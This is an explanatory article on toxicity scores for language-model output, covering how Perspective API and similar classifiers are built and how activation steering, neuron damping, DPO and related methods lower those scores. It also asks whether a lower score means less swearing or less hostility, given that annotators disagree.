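# What a lower toxicity score means when people disagree about toxicity

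## What a toxicity score is and what it is used to claim

A toxicity score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely people are to find a piece of text toxic, meaning roughly that it is rude or hostile enough to spoil a conversation. The score comes from a toxicity classifier, a program that has learned to score text from comments that people have already judged. Newspapers and online forums use classifiers to moderate what their readers post. Researchers also use them to score the output of language models, which generate text by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time. If the scores fall after a change to the model, the researchers usually report that toxicity fell.

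*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Given the opening "Holy", the model continued with an expletive and then "I'm so glad I got this book." The researchers then subtracted a single vector, a list of numbers that they had linked to toxic language, from the model's internal state as it ran. With the same opening, it produced "Cow! I've been waiting for this for a while." The classifier's scores dropped over a larger set of openings, and the paper concludes that such subtractions reduce toxicity.

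GPT-2 stopped swearing here, but whether it became less toxic depends on what the reader means by toxicity. Readers who think bad language is toxic in itself will see an improvement, while those who take toxicity to mean hostility towards people will see no reduction, because both continuations are cheerful and neither insults anyone.

Two more openings from the same experiment gave different results. The model first continued "You are such a piece of" with the expletive and then repeated the whole insult. After the subtraction, it continued with "work. I've been working on this for a while". Calling someone a piece of work is also unkind, but few people would consider it as bad as the original. The model first completed "So I'm starting to think she's full of" with the expletive and afterwards with "it", which removes the obscenity but keeps the accusation.

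### From several judgments to one number

Lee and colleagues took their scores from Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. It was for years the standard tool in this research. According to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, the service was meant to help publishers and platforms predict how others in a conversation are likely to perceive a comment. More than 1,000 partners have used it since 2017. Jigsaw will end the service on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but the published results that depend on it will remain.

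Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and will probably make someone leave the conversation. The definition therefore depends partly on how a reader reacts, but it does not specify which reader. It also does not mention swearing, which the service measures with a separate Profanity score. Insults, threats and attacks on identity have their own scores too. In practice, these scores tend to rise and fall together. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, a 2023 study of German tweets, found a median correlation of 0.85 among five of them, including toxicity and profanity. This may have more to do with how people write on Twitter, where insults often include swearwords, than with any fault in the classifier. Still, a classifier trained on similar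 text would have few examples from which to learn the difference between toxicity and profanity.

A toxicity score starts with human ratings. Jigsaw recruits annotators online, shows each comment to several of them, and asks each to choose among "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) gives this wording for the 1.8 million comments that Jigsaw released to researchers, and calls the task "inherently complex and subjective". Ten annotators saw each of those comments and more than a hundred saw some of them, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023).

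Each comment's label is then the share of annotators who called it toxic. If six out of ten say "toxic", the label is 0.6. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* reports that three to ten annotators judged each comment behind Perspective API.

Next, a classifier learns to reproduce the labels from the text alone. A common training rule, cross-entropy, charges it a penalty on each comment of

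−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)],

where *y* is the label and *p* is the classifier's output. When *y* is 0.6 the penalty is smallest at *p* = 0.6, so the classifier does best by matching the share of annotators. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a version of the service that learns by a rule of this kind, from 38 million annotated records, and returns a single value between 0 and 1. After training, the classifier can score text that no annotator has ever read, including anything a language model generates.

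A toxicity score is best understood as a prediction of the share of annotators who would call a text toxic. A score of 0.6 predicts that about six in ten would, but it does not measure how bad the text is. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) points out that a text scored 0.7 is not more severely toxic than one scored 0.5; the classifier is only more certain that it is toxic. The labels can even reverse the order of severity. A mildly rude remark that all ten annotators call toxic gets a label of 1.0, while a remark that four find vile and six find harmless gets 0.4. The label is also the same regardless of which annotators call the text toxic, as long as their number is the same.

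### Scoring a language model

To score a model rather than a comment, researchers first have it generate text. They usually use a benchmark introduced in *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). Gehman and colleagues collected sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored them with Perspective API. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, because a random sample would have contained few toxic ones. They then split each sentence in two and used the first halves as prompts. This produced about 100,000 prompts of around a dozen tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), of which about 22,000 score 0.5 or more. The model continues each prompt 25 times, for up to 20 tokens each time, with some randomness in word choice so that the continuations differ. Perspective API then scores every continuation.

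Two measures summarise the results. *Expected Maximum Toxicity* is the highest of the 25 scores for a prompt, averaged over all prompts. *Probability of Toxicity* is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations reaches 0.5. A small case with two prompts, and three continuations for each, shows how they work:

| Prompt | Scores of its continuations | Highest score | Any at 0.5 or more? |
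|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.7 | yes |
| B | 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.4 | no |

Expected Maximum Toxicity is (0.7 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.55. Probability of Toxicity is one prompt out of two, or 0.5.

Probability of Toxicity is 50% here even though five of the six continuations score below the threshold, so the name will mislead anyone who takes it to mean the chance that a given continuation is toxic. Both measures also depend only on each prompt's worst continuation. Suppose an intervention lowers the 0.7 score to 0.45, perhaps by removing one swearword, and leaves the other five scores unchanged. Expected Maximum Toxicity drops to 0.425 and Probability of Toxicity drops to zero, although the classifier predicts that nearly half of annotators would still object to that continuation.

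The score also depends on the number of continuations drawn per prompt. If 3% of a model's continuations were toxic, independently of one another, a set of 25 would include at least one toxic continuation 53% of the time, and a set of five only 14% of the time. Stanford AIMS's *RealToxicityPrompts* warns for this reason that results from HELM, a Stanford test suite that draws five continuations per prompt, are not directly comparable with the original measures. On the original measures, GPT-2 had a Probability of Toxicity of 0.88 after toxic prompts and 0.48 after non-toxic ones. The second figure caused some alarm because it meant that non-toxic prompts could also lead to toxic continuations.

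Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective API against human judgment. Three of them rated 100 web documents and 100 passages by GPT-2. Their ratings agreed with Perspective API 88% of the time on the web documents, with a correlation of 0.83, and 80% of the time on GPT-2's text, with a correlation of 0.65. Three colleagues on one project are a narrow panel, but lower agreement on GPT-2's text is plausible because Perspective API was trained on comments that people wrote, and a machine's continuation, cut off after 20 tokens, is a different sort of text.

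### Changing the model from the inside

A language model calculates the next token from the text it is given. Training sets the model's *weights*, the numbers that stay fixed from one text to the next. Its *activations* are the intermediate numbers in the calculation, which change with the text. A *neuron* is one small unit of the calculation, and its activation is the single number it produces at a given moment.

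In the GPT-2 that Lee and colleagues used, a list of 1,024 activations passes through 24 layers. Each layer contains 4,096 neurons, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector of weights to the list, multiplied by the neuron's current activation. Some of these vectors make particular words more likely. The vector in the "Holy" example belongs to one such neuron, and the words it promotes most strongly are nearly all obscenities. The intervention was a subtraction at the last layer,

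*x* ← *x* − α*v*,

where *x* is the list of activations, *v* is the vector and α sets the strength. (Usage varies. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, call any single position in the list a neuron.)

An internal intervention is any change of this kind to a model's activations or weights. Other methods change the prompt, the training data or the output. Prompting changes the text the model reads, such as by adding a request to be polite, but not how the model processes it. Filtering the training data means training a new model on cleaner text. Welbl and colleagues removed every document above a chosen Perspective API score, and their strictest cut-off, 0.05, kept 22% of the documents. Filtering the output leaves the model unchanged and discards some of the text it produces. Welbl and colleagues also tested this method, generating up to four continuations and stopping at the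 first one that a separate classifier scored below 0.01.

Internal interventions appeal to researchers largely because they take little compute. Retraining a model for every new constraint is impractical, as Fereidouni and colleagues observe, but adding or subtracting a vector while the model runs takes almost no extra compute. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that word filters miss toxicity that depends on context, and that further training on curated examples requires a lot of human annotation. Its method acts on attention heads, the parts of the model that carry information from one token to another, by either shifting their activations during generation or permanently changing their weights.

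Researchers report large effects. With the method of Fereidouni and colleagues, the share of toxic continuations from Gemma-3, a Google model, fell from 6.52% to 0.48%. This is a third measure, the proportion of continuations that a classifier marks as toxic; in the small case above it would be one in six. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) reports toxicity up to 8.2 times lower in the older Gemma2-2B. Programs judged toxicity in both experiments. The *GAPS* experiment used a classifier, and the other used both a classifier and an LLM judge, which is a large language model that rates texts according to written instructions.

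### Three readings of a lower score

A lower score can reflect three different changes in the text. The output may have become less toxic in everyone's judgment, as GPT-2's "piece of" continuation comes close to doing. It may have become less toxic only to some readers. When the text says a woman is full of "it" instead of a stronger word, the change is an improvement for readers who object to obscenity but not for those who object only to the contempt. Or the output may have lost a feature that raises the score without being toxic, such as harmless swearing by somebody delighted with a book. The classification of the "Holy" example is open to dispute, since some readers object to an expletive no matter whom it is aimed at.

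There is some evidence that Perspective API reacts to a good deal besides swearing. Gehman and colleagues applied a filter that stopped GPT-2 from producing any word on a long list of profanity and slurs. If the score did little more than count such words, it should have fallen sharply, but Probability of Toxicity fell only from 0.88 to 0.81 after toxic prompts and from 0.48 to 0.43 after non-toxic prompts. The drop was small partly because this measure needs only one toxic continuation in 25, but Expected Maximum Toxicity did not fall far either, from 0.75 to 0.68 after toxic prompts.

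We can't determine from the filter what else it reacts to, or whether all of that should be called toxicity. Gehman and colleagues warned that their measure may be biased towards surface cues in the wording, and that the classifier's biases limit what we can conclude about how well a detoxification method works. An average over thousands of continuations can also combine all three kinds of change. Gemma-3's drop from 6.52% to 0.48% would be the same whether every continuation that fell below the threshold had been abuse or half of them had been friendly swearing.

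## How internal interventions lower the score

To lower a toxicity score from inside a model, researchers must first identify which of its activations or weights to change. They usually run texts labelled toxic or non-toxic through the model and look for what differs inside it. They then alter that part, let the model continue a set of prompts and score the continuations. Two papers from 2024 supplied the basic methods. One method subtracts a direction from the activations, and the other damps individual neurons. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 refines these methods by choosing more carefully where to intervene or by intervening only some of the time.

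### Subtracting a direction

Lee and colleagues located toxicity in GPT-2 medium with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads a model's activations instead of the text. They fed the model 561,808 Jigsaw comments, each labelled toxic or non-toxic, and averaged its 1,024 activations at the last layer over all the tokens of a comment. The probe multiplies each average by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability:

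P(toxic) = σ(*w* · *x̄*),

where *x̄* is the list of averages, *w* is the list of weights and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. After training on nine tenths of the comments, the probe classified 94% of the rest correctly. How impressive that is depends on the mix, since a probe that always answered "non-toxic" would also do well if few of the comments were toxic.

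The weights *w* define a direction in the space of activations. The further a text's activations lie along it, the higher the probability of toxicity that the probe assigns. Lee and colleagues compared this direction with the fixed vector that each neuron adds to the activations. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They kept the 128 closest vectors and listed the words that each one makes more likely. The words closest to *w* are almost all obscenities, and so are most of those promoted by the neuron in the "Holy" example. Other vectors promote words of contempt, such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant" for one vector and "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward" for another. Swearing and contempt are therefore at least partly separate in GPT-2's weights, even though the labels count both as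 "toxic".

As in the "Holy" example, the intervention subtracts a multiple of a vector, here α*w*, from the activations *x* at the last layer. If we ignore a normalisation step and the last layer's remaining computation, the model gives each word a probability proportional to exp(*e* · *x*), where *e* is the word's vector. Subtracting α*w* multiplies that exponential by exp(−α *e* · *w*). If *e* · *w* is 2 for an expletive and 0 for "cow", and α is 1, the odds of the expletive against "cow" fall to exp(−2), or about 14%, of what they were. They fall by the same factor whether the expletive would have insulted somebody or praised a book.

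Lee and colleagues ran the test on the 1,199 "challenge" prompts of RealToxicityPrompts, which draw extremely toxic continuations from language models. Besides the probe direction, they tried the vector of a single neuron and the main direction that the 128 vectors share. They also trained a version of the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour some continuations over others.

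| Change to GPT-2 medium | Perspective API score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Subtract the probe direction | 0.245 | 23.56 |
| Subtract one neuron's vector | 0.305 | 23.30 |
| Subtract the main shared direction | 0.268 | 23.48 |
| Train with DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote. It is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *pᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th of *N* tokens. A perplexity of 21.7 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 22 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Researchers report perplexity because a crude intervention can lower a toxicity score by making the model's text much worse. Here the damage was small, and a second check, the overlap between the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences and the real ones, stayed at 0.193 with the probe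 direction.

Lee and colleagues chose α so that perplexity would be close to the DPO model's. This makes the rows of the table comparable, but 0.245 is the score for only one value of α. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the subtraction in four models and found that a larger α lowers the score further and raises perplexity. The perplexity figures also come from Wikipedia articles, which contain hardly any friendly swearing, so they would barely change if the model lost it. The three vectors in the table all promote mainly obscenities and crude insults, so the fall from 0.453 mostly shows how the score changes when those words become rarer.

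### Damping neurons

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, looked for individual neurons that respond to toxic text. Their method, AurA, runs 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Jigsaw sentences through a model and records each neuron's highest response to each sentence. A neuron that tends to respond more strongly to the toxic sentences can serve as a crude toxicity detector. AurA measures how good a detector it is by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic sentence gets a higher response than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. AUROC is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect detector.

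AurA multiplies the response of every neuron whose AUROC exceeds 0.5 by

1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5).

For a neuron with an AUROC of 0.8, the factor is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, so its response shrinks to 40% of its usual size. A neuron at 0.55 keeps 90% of its response, a perfect detector (AUROC of 1) keeps none, and neurons at or below 0.5 are unchanged. Because the factors are fixed, engineers can multiply them into the weights once and run the model at its usual speed. There is also no strength parameter to tune, unlike the α used in subtraction.

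A neuron that responds to toxic sentences does not necessarily help to produce them. The best evidence that these neurons do is a control experiment on MPT-7B in which Suau and colleagues damped neurons at random. Perplexity got worse and toxicity hardly changed, which suggests that the lower score from damping the toxicity-responsive neurons is not just a side effect of damaging the model. The strength of the damping also matters. Silencing every neuron above 0.5 raised MPT-7B's perplexity from 5.98 to more than 1,000, whereas AurA, a gentler method, raised it by 0.34 and cut the toxicity score by a factor of 1.8.

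Suau and colleagues scored the output with an open classifier built on RoBERTa, a language model designed for analysing text. They chose it over Perspective API because Google does not publish that classifier and might discontinue it. The two classifiers agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is fairly high, but the classifiers could still disagree on many texts.

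The models continued 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, 25 times each:

| | Falcon-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, all prompts | 0.382 → 0.180 | 0.380 → 0.173 |
| After toxic prompts | 0.737 → 0.522 | 0.738 → 0.486 |
| After non-toxic prompts | 0.286 → 0.087 | 0.283 → 0.088 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia | 9.00 → 9.52 | 6.24 → 6.96 |
| Average on five common-sense tests | 0.504 → 0.480 | 0.572 → 0.572 |

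Both scores more than halved, but the reductions were uneven. Falcon's score fell by 70% after non-toxic prompts but only 29% after toxic ones, where the prompt had already accounted for half of the problem. The older GPT2-XL improved much less, from 0.382 to 0.289. In Mistral, completely silencing a well-chosen number of neurons worked better than AurA, lowering the score to 0.103 with slightly lower perplexity. However, that number differs between models, and someone has to search for it.

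AurA also made existing toxic text less probable. Suau and colleagues measured perplexity on Jigsaw comments from six categories, including obscenity, insults, threats and identity hate. Perplexity rose by a median of 193 on these comments but barely changed on Wikipedia. However, the method is limited by the sentences it uses. When the researchers preceded the prompt with certain instructions telling the model to be unethical and foolish, AurA did not reduce toxicity. They suggest that the Jigsaw sentences do not necessarily cover those ideas.

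### What preference training changes inside

DPO adjusts all the weights of a model, and at first sight it has little in common with subtracting a vector. It learns from pairs of continuations of the same prompt, a preferred one *y*₊ and a rejected one *y*₋. The loss on each pair is

−log σ(β[log(π(*y*₊)/π₀(*y*₊)) − log(π(*y*₋)/π₀(*y*₋))]),

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model and β is a constant. The loss shrinks as the model comes to favour the preferred continuation more than the original did.

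Developers who train chatbots this way often collect preferences from people, but Lee and colleagues generated theirs with GPT-2. The model continued sentences from Wikipedia twice, once normally and once while their Jigsaw probe pushed its activations towards toxicity. They labelled the normal continuation as preferred. They made 24,576 pairs, and training levelled off after about 6,000. The DPO model's score of 0.208 therefore depends on the same Jigsaw labels as the 0.245 they got by subtraction.

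DPO changed the weights very little. The vectors associated with toxic words remain in the weights, but the trained model activates them less. Lee and colleagues attributed DPO's effect to this drop in activation.

Yang and colleagues tested that explanation by activation patching. In the original model, they set 256 neurons to their average activations after DPO and changed nothing else. They chose the neurons whose vectors lie closest to a Jigsaw probe. If those neurons were responsible for the effect, the patched model should score nearly as low as the DPO model on Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier. GPT-2 medium scored 0.545 originally, 0.465 with the patch and 0.210 after full DPO, so the patch reproduced 24% of the drop. The share was 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. The original explanation was therefore incomplete even for GPT-2, the model it was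 about, and it accounts for very little of the drop in Llama and Gemma.

The rest of the effect comes from small shifts across the network. A neuron's push along the toxicity direction is its activation multiplied by its vector's alignment with that direction, and either number can be negative. DPO can therefore weaken the push by lowering the activation of neurons that point towards toxicity or by raising the activation of neurons that point away from it. Yang and colleagues found both kinds of change, but only 52% to 58% of neurons changed in a way that weakened the push, and the others partly cancelled them out. When they patched all the neurons that weakened the push together, the toxicity score fell below that of DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral and ended slightly above it in Llama and Gemma.

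They then turned this finding into a method that needs no training and changes the activations of somewhat more than half of the neurons by 1%. Guided by the Jigsaw probe, it matched or beat DPO's score in all four models. A second version doesn't use the probe. It computes a toxicity direction by subtracting the average vector of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome" from the average vector of five swearwords. Adjusting 60% of neurons this way lowered the Detoxify score from 0.545 to 0.238 in GPT-2, where DPO had reached 0.210, and from 0.507 to 0.162 in Mistral, where DPO had reached 0.191. Overlap with real Wikipedia text fell somewhat, for example from 0.221 to 0.200 in Mistral.

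This second version used no annotator labels, yet it lowered the score about as much as training on thousands of pairs. It may have removed more than swearing, because the vectors for swearwords are probably close to those for many insults, and the change affects most of the network. But a large fall in the score evidently does not prove that a method has found anything broader than bad language.

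### Features and attention heads

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to change one behaviour by adjusting that neuron. One remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of directions. There are many more directions than the layer has neurons, but only a few are active at a time. Each direction is called a feature and ideally represents one recognisable concept.

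In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used features of this kind to detoxify GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. To find the relevant ones, they compiled a string of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms and noted which features responded most strongly or most often. They discarded irrelevant features by hand, using automatically written descriptions, which left three to eight per layer. They could then switch a feature off or subtract a multiple of its direction. They tried the subtraction at every token of every text, at every token of any text that activates the feature, and only at the tokens that activate it.

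Switching features off lowered Detoxify's score modestly, by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. Subtraction at every token lowered it far more. At the greatest strength, Gemma's score was 0.11. Yang and colleagues had measured 0.488 for the unaltered model on the same prompts with the same classifier. GPT-2's score came close to zero. The paper reports reductions up to 20% greater than those of competing methods.

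GPT-2's toxicity score was near zero because its text had become incoherent, and incoherent text rarely offends anyone. Goyal and colleagues had an LLM judge rate the fluency of 250 continuations per setting, and at a strength of 1.5 or more, nearly everything GPT-2 wrote was incoherent. Yet accuracy on seven standard tests of language and reasoning hardly changed, dropping by at most about 6%, so a reader with only those results would have thought the model was intact. Gemma stayed about as fluent as before in most settings, so its lower score needs a different explanation.

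The choice of autoencoder also affects the score. When Goyal and colleagues switched from an autoencoder with 16,000 features to one with 65,000, steering Gemma with the best single feature left its toxicity score 0.062 higher on average than with the smaller autoencoder. The larger autoencoder had split toxicity into several narrower features, and adding their directions together closed most of the gap. The list of words determines which of these features the researchers select. Goyal and colleagues call their definition of toxicity narrow because it concentrates on profanity, vulgarity and derogatory remarks.

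Goyal and colleagues also asked a steered, instruction-tuned Gemma about the history of a swearword and the harm slurs do. It answered much as before, except that some of the offensive words were censored or garbled. They regard this as the ideal outcome, though someone studying the words, such as a lexicographer, might disagree.

Wang and colleagues worked with attention heads and used pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences rather than separate collections of each. Two of their three datasets, ToxiGen and Implicit Hate, include many sentences that are hostile towards groups but contain no swearing. For each sentence in these two datasets, they had another language model, Vicuna-13B, write one toxic and one non-toxic paraphrase. The third dataset, ParaDetox, pairs toxic sentences with polite versions written by people. The sentences in a pair are about the same subject, so a difference in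 their activations is less likely to reflect the topic.

Their criterion for choosing heads is the *probability of necessity and sufficiency*. For a feature *Z* and a label *Y*, it is

P(*Y* would be toxic with *Z*, and would not be toxic without *Z*).

Nobody can observe the same text both with and without the feature, so Wang and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They fit a linear model that predicts the label from a head's activations and a stand-in for influences that all heads share, such as topic and style. The estimate depends on how well the stand-in captures those influences, and they do not claim to have established the model's full causal structure. An older method, inference-time intervention, picks the heads from which a probe can best predict the label.

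Choosing heads by the causal criterion usually lowered toxicity scores modestly more than the older criterion did. On ToxiGen, Detoxify's score for Llama-3-8B was 0.250 without intervention, 0.208 with the older choice of heads and 0.183 with the new one. The headline claim is "up to 5.34%" greater toxicity reduction than the baselines. This matches the result for Qwen-7B on ParaDetox, where the three scores were 0.456, 0.435 and 0.381. The last two differ by 0.0534 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new score is therefore 12% lower than the older method's and 16% lower than the unaltered model's. The largest drop was Qwen-7B's on Implicit Hate, from 0.283 to 0.145.

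As in GPT-2, stronger settings made the toxicity score misleadingly low. With 72 heads and double strength, Llama-3-8B scored 0.011 on ParaDetox, but its fluency fell from 1.47 to 0.45 out of 2. Wang and colleagues recommend milder settings.

In some of their sample outputs, steering changed the claim itself rather than just removing an expletive. When the prompt was that women should be submissive to their husbands, the unaltered Llama-3-8B called this their natural role, while the steered model called the idea outdated and recommended mutual respect. Readers who care about contempt more than about language would notice the change. However, the researchers selected these examples, and we cannot tell from the average score how often such reversals happen.

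### Steering with feedback and conditions

Most recent methods use a steering vector, which is the average activation on non-toxic texts minus the average on toxic ones. Adding it moves the model's activations from the toxic average towards the other. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* compares this with a thermostat that heats in proportion to how cold the room is. Such a controller tends to settle a little short of its target, because the correction fades as the error shrinks. Engineers have a standard cure, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, and the paper applies it from layer to layer:

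*u*(*k*) = *K*ₚ *r*(*k*) + *K*ᵢ Σ *r*(*j*) + *K*_d [*r*(*k*) − *r*(*k*−1)].

Here *u*(*k*) is the change at layer *k*, *r*(*k*) is the difference between the two averages at that layer, the sum runs over all earlier layers, and the three *K*s are constants. The middle term strengthens the correction the longer a difference persists. The last term depends on how the difference is changing, which keeps the correction from overshooting.

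The claim of an eightfold reduction rests on the share of continuations that a RoBERTa classifier marked as toxic. Two LLM judges rated the same models less favourably:

| | Gemma2-2B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa classifier | 4.17% → 0.51% | 5.80% → 0.72% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct as judge | 13.42% → 2.90% | 15.00% → 4.36% |
| QVQ-72B as judge | 14.17% → 3.40% | 15.81% → 4.90% |

The judges still found a large effect, with toxicity falling by a factor of three to five. But they found around three times as much toxicity as the classifier did in the unsteered output, and six to seven times as much in the steered output, so the steering may have been most effective against the kind of toxicity that the classifier recognises. Steering moderately reduced Gemma's performance, raising its perplexity from 13.98 to 15.22 and lowering its accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general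 knowledge and reasoning, from 53.1% to 51.3%. The same experiments also tested AurA, the 2024 method, and other researchers have therefore reproduced its effect: it roughly halved the classifier's toxicity figure for Gemma and cut it to a third for Llama.

Steering every token also disturbs text that needs no correction. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, added a gate at each layer to avoid this. The gate is a small probe that estimates how much the current activation *t* resembles toxic text. If *T*(*t*) is the fully steered activation and *h* is the gate's estimate, between 0 and 1, the model continues with

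(1 − *h*)*t* + *h* *T*(*t*).

The gate scales the correction by *h*, so when *h* is 0.1, a tenth of the correction is applied. In one example, a model was steered away from bananas. Without the gate, two of three steering methods turned the opening of a fairy tale into talk of computer code. With the gate, all three kept the old man in the story, and bananas still disappeared from the response to a prompt about a monkey's breakfast.

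This method, DSAS for short, needs very little data: 32 toxic sentences, 32 non-toxic ones to steer towards, and 32 more as a sample of text to leave unchanged. All of them come from RealToxicityPrompts, where the toxicity labels are scores from a classifier, the Perspective API, rather than ratings from annotators.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared methods that were allowed to raise perplexity by at most 5% and lower MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. They used prompts from a separate collection designed to provoke toxic answers and scored the answers with a RoBERTa classifier. For Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, the toxicity figure was 25.5% without steering, 13.7% with a plain steering vector and 8.6% with the gate. In Gemma 2, a version that learns the gate and the steering together reduced the figure from 18.5% to 0.9%. For the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, it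 fell from 29.4% to 9.8% at best.

The latest refinement, GAPS, adds gates for individual positions in the list of activations, which Fereidouni and colleagues call neurons. One gate takes up AurA's idea of ranking neurons by AUROC, but excludes those that could have departed from 0.5 by luck. With *m* toxic and *n* non-toxic examples, the AUROC of a useless neuron varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

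√((*m* + *n* + 1) / (12*mn*)).

Only neurons more than seven standard deviations away qualify. With 700 examples of each kind, that means an AUROC below 0.39 or above 0.61. (Put AurA's 500 and 2,000 sentences into the formula and the standard deviation is about 0.014. A useless neuron one standard deviation above 0.5 would lose about 3% of its response for no reason.)

The other gate checks whether a neuron is currently behaving as it does in toxic text. It models the neuron's activations with two bell curves, one for toxic examples and one for non-toxic examples, and steers only if the current value fits the toxic curve better. For example, if the curves have equal widths and the toxic one is centred on 1 and the non-toxic one on 0, the neuron is corrected only when its activation is above 0.5.

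Fereidouni and colleagues got their best result in Gemma-3, where adding the gates to DSAS cut the share of toxic continuations from 3.52% to 0.48%. When they combined the gates with CAST, an older conditional method, the share fell from 3.70% to 2.14% in Gemma-3 and from 3.56% to 2.12% in Qwen-3.

### Which labels, which instrument

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the experiments have different baselines even when they use the same model. Several of them use Gemma-2-2B. Unaltered, it has an average Detoxify score of 0.488 on the challenge prompts. A RoBERTa classifier marks 4.17% of its continuations as toxic on a random sample of RealToxicityPrompts, and 18.5% on the prompts designed to provoke toxicity. PID steering reached 0.51% and DSAS reached 0.9% on tests of different difficulty.

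The choice of classifier can affect the results even when the prompts stay the same. On the challenge prompts, GPT-2 medium started at 0.453 in Lee and colleagues' experiment, which used Perspective API, and at 0.545 in Yang and colleagues' experiment, which used Detoxify. DPO lowered these scores by 54% and 61%, respectively, but the two groups trained their models separately, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference. Goyal and colleagues scored one set of Gemma's continuations with both classifiers and found a correlation of 0.91. This suggests that the classifiers mostly rank texts alike, but it doesn't show whether they respond to the same features of a text or whether those are the right features.

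The table below shows where each method's notion of toxicity came from and how the researchers checked the result. Most of the additional checks would show whether a model had lost fluency or knowledge, but not whether it had stopped using swear words in friendly conversation.

| Method | Labels or texts that located toxicity | Instrument that scored the output | Other quantities checked |
|---|---|---|---|
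| Subtracting a direction (Lee and colleagues) | 561,808 Jigsaw comments | Perspective API | Perplexity; overlap with Wikipedia text |
| DPO (Lee and colleagues) | Pairs generated with the Jigsaw probe | Perspective API | Perplexity; overlap with Wikipedia text |
| AurA (Suau and colleagues) | 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Jigsaw sentences | RoBERTa classifier; a lexicon of hurtful words | Perplexity; five common-sense tests; human ratings |
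| Small shifts in many neurons (Yang and colleagues) | Jigsaw probe, or five swearwords and five friendly words | Detoxify | Perplexity; overlap with Wikipedia text |
| Sparse-autoencoder features (Goyal and colleagues) | The researchers' own string of profane and derogatory terms | Detoxify; Perspective API for one setting | Fluency by LLM judge; seven language and reasoning tests |
| Causally selected attention heads (Wang and colleagues) | Toxic and non-toxic pairs from ToxiGen, Implicit Hate and ParaDetox | Detoxify | Perplexity; fluency by LLM judge; school mathematics; human ratings |
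| PID steering (*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*) | Contrasting sets of toxic and non-toxic texts | RoBERTa classifier; two LLM judges | Perplexity; MMLU |
| DSAS (Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues) | 96 sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, labelled by Perspective API | RoBERTa classifier | Perplexity; MMLU |
| GAPS (Fereidouni and colleagues) | Contrasting sets of toxic and non-toxic texts | RoBERTa classifier | Perplexity; MMLU |

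## How people disagree about what is toxic

Jigsaw's labels record how many annotators called a comment toxic, but not why the others disagreed. If the others were careless, better procedures would remove the disagreement, and a lower score would mean the same thing to everybody. But if they don't mind swearing, or see nothing wrong with a particular remark about women, a lower score would mean different things to different people.

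### How much they disagree

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest survey, in which 17,280 people in the United States rated comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan in batches of 20. Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments. The main question was "How toxic do you personally find this comment?", with five answers from "Not at all toxic" to "Extremely toxic". Participants who found a comment at least slightly toxic ticked their reasons, such as insult, profanity or threat. Everyone said whether they would want to see such a comment and whether it should be allowed online. The researchers asked participants what "toxic" meant to them instead of defining it.

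All five people gave the same answer for only 15% of the comments. The other 85% includes any comment that four people rated "Not at all toxic" and the fifth rated "Slightly toxic". Kumar and colleagues also deliberately included many contentious comments. They took half of their sample from comments that Perspective API scored between 0.5 and 0.8, because a pilot had shown that people agreed least about comments with middling to fairly high scores. A random sample of online comments, most of them harmless, would produce less disagreement.

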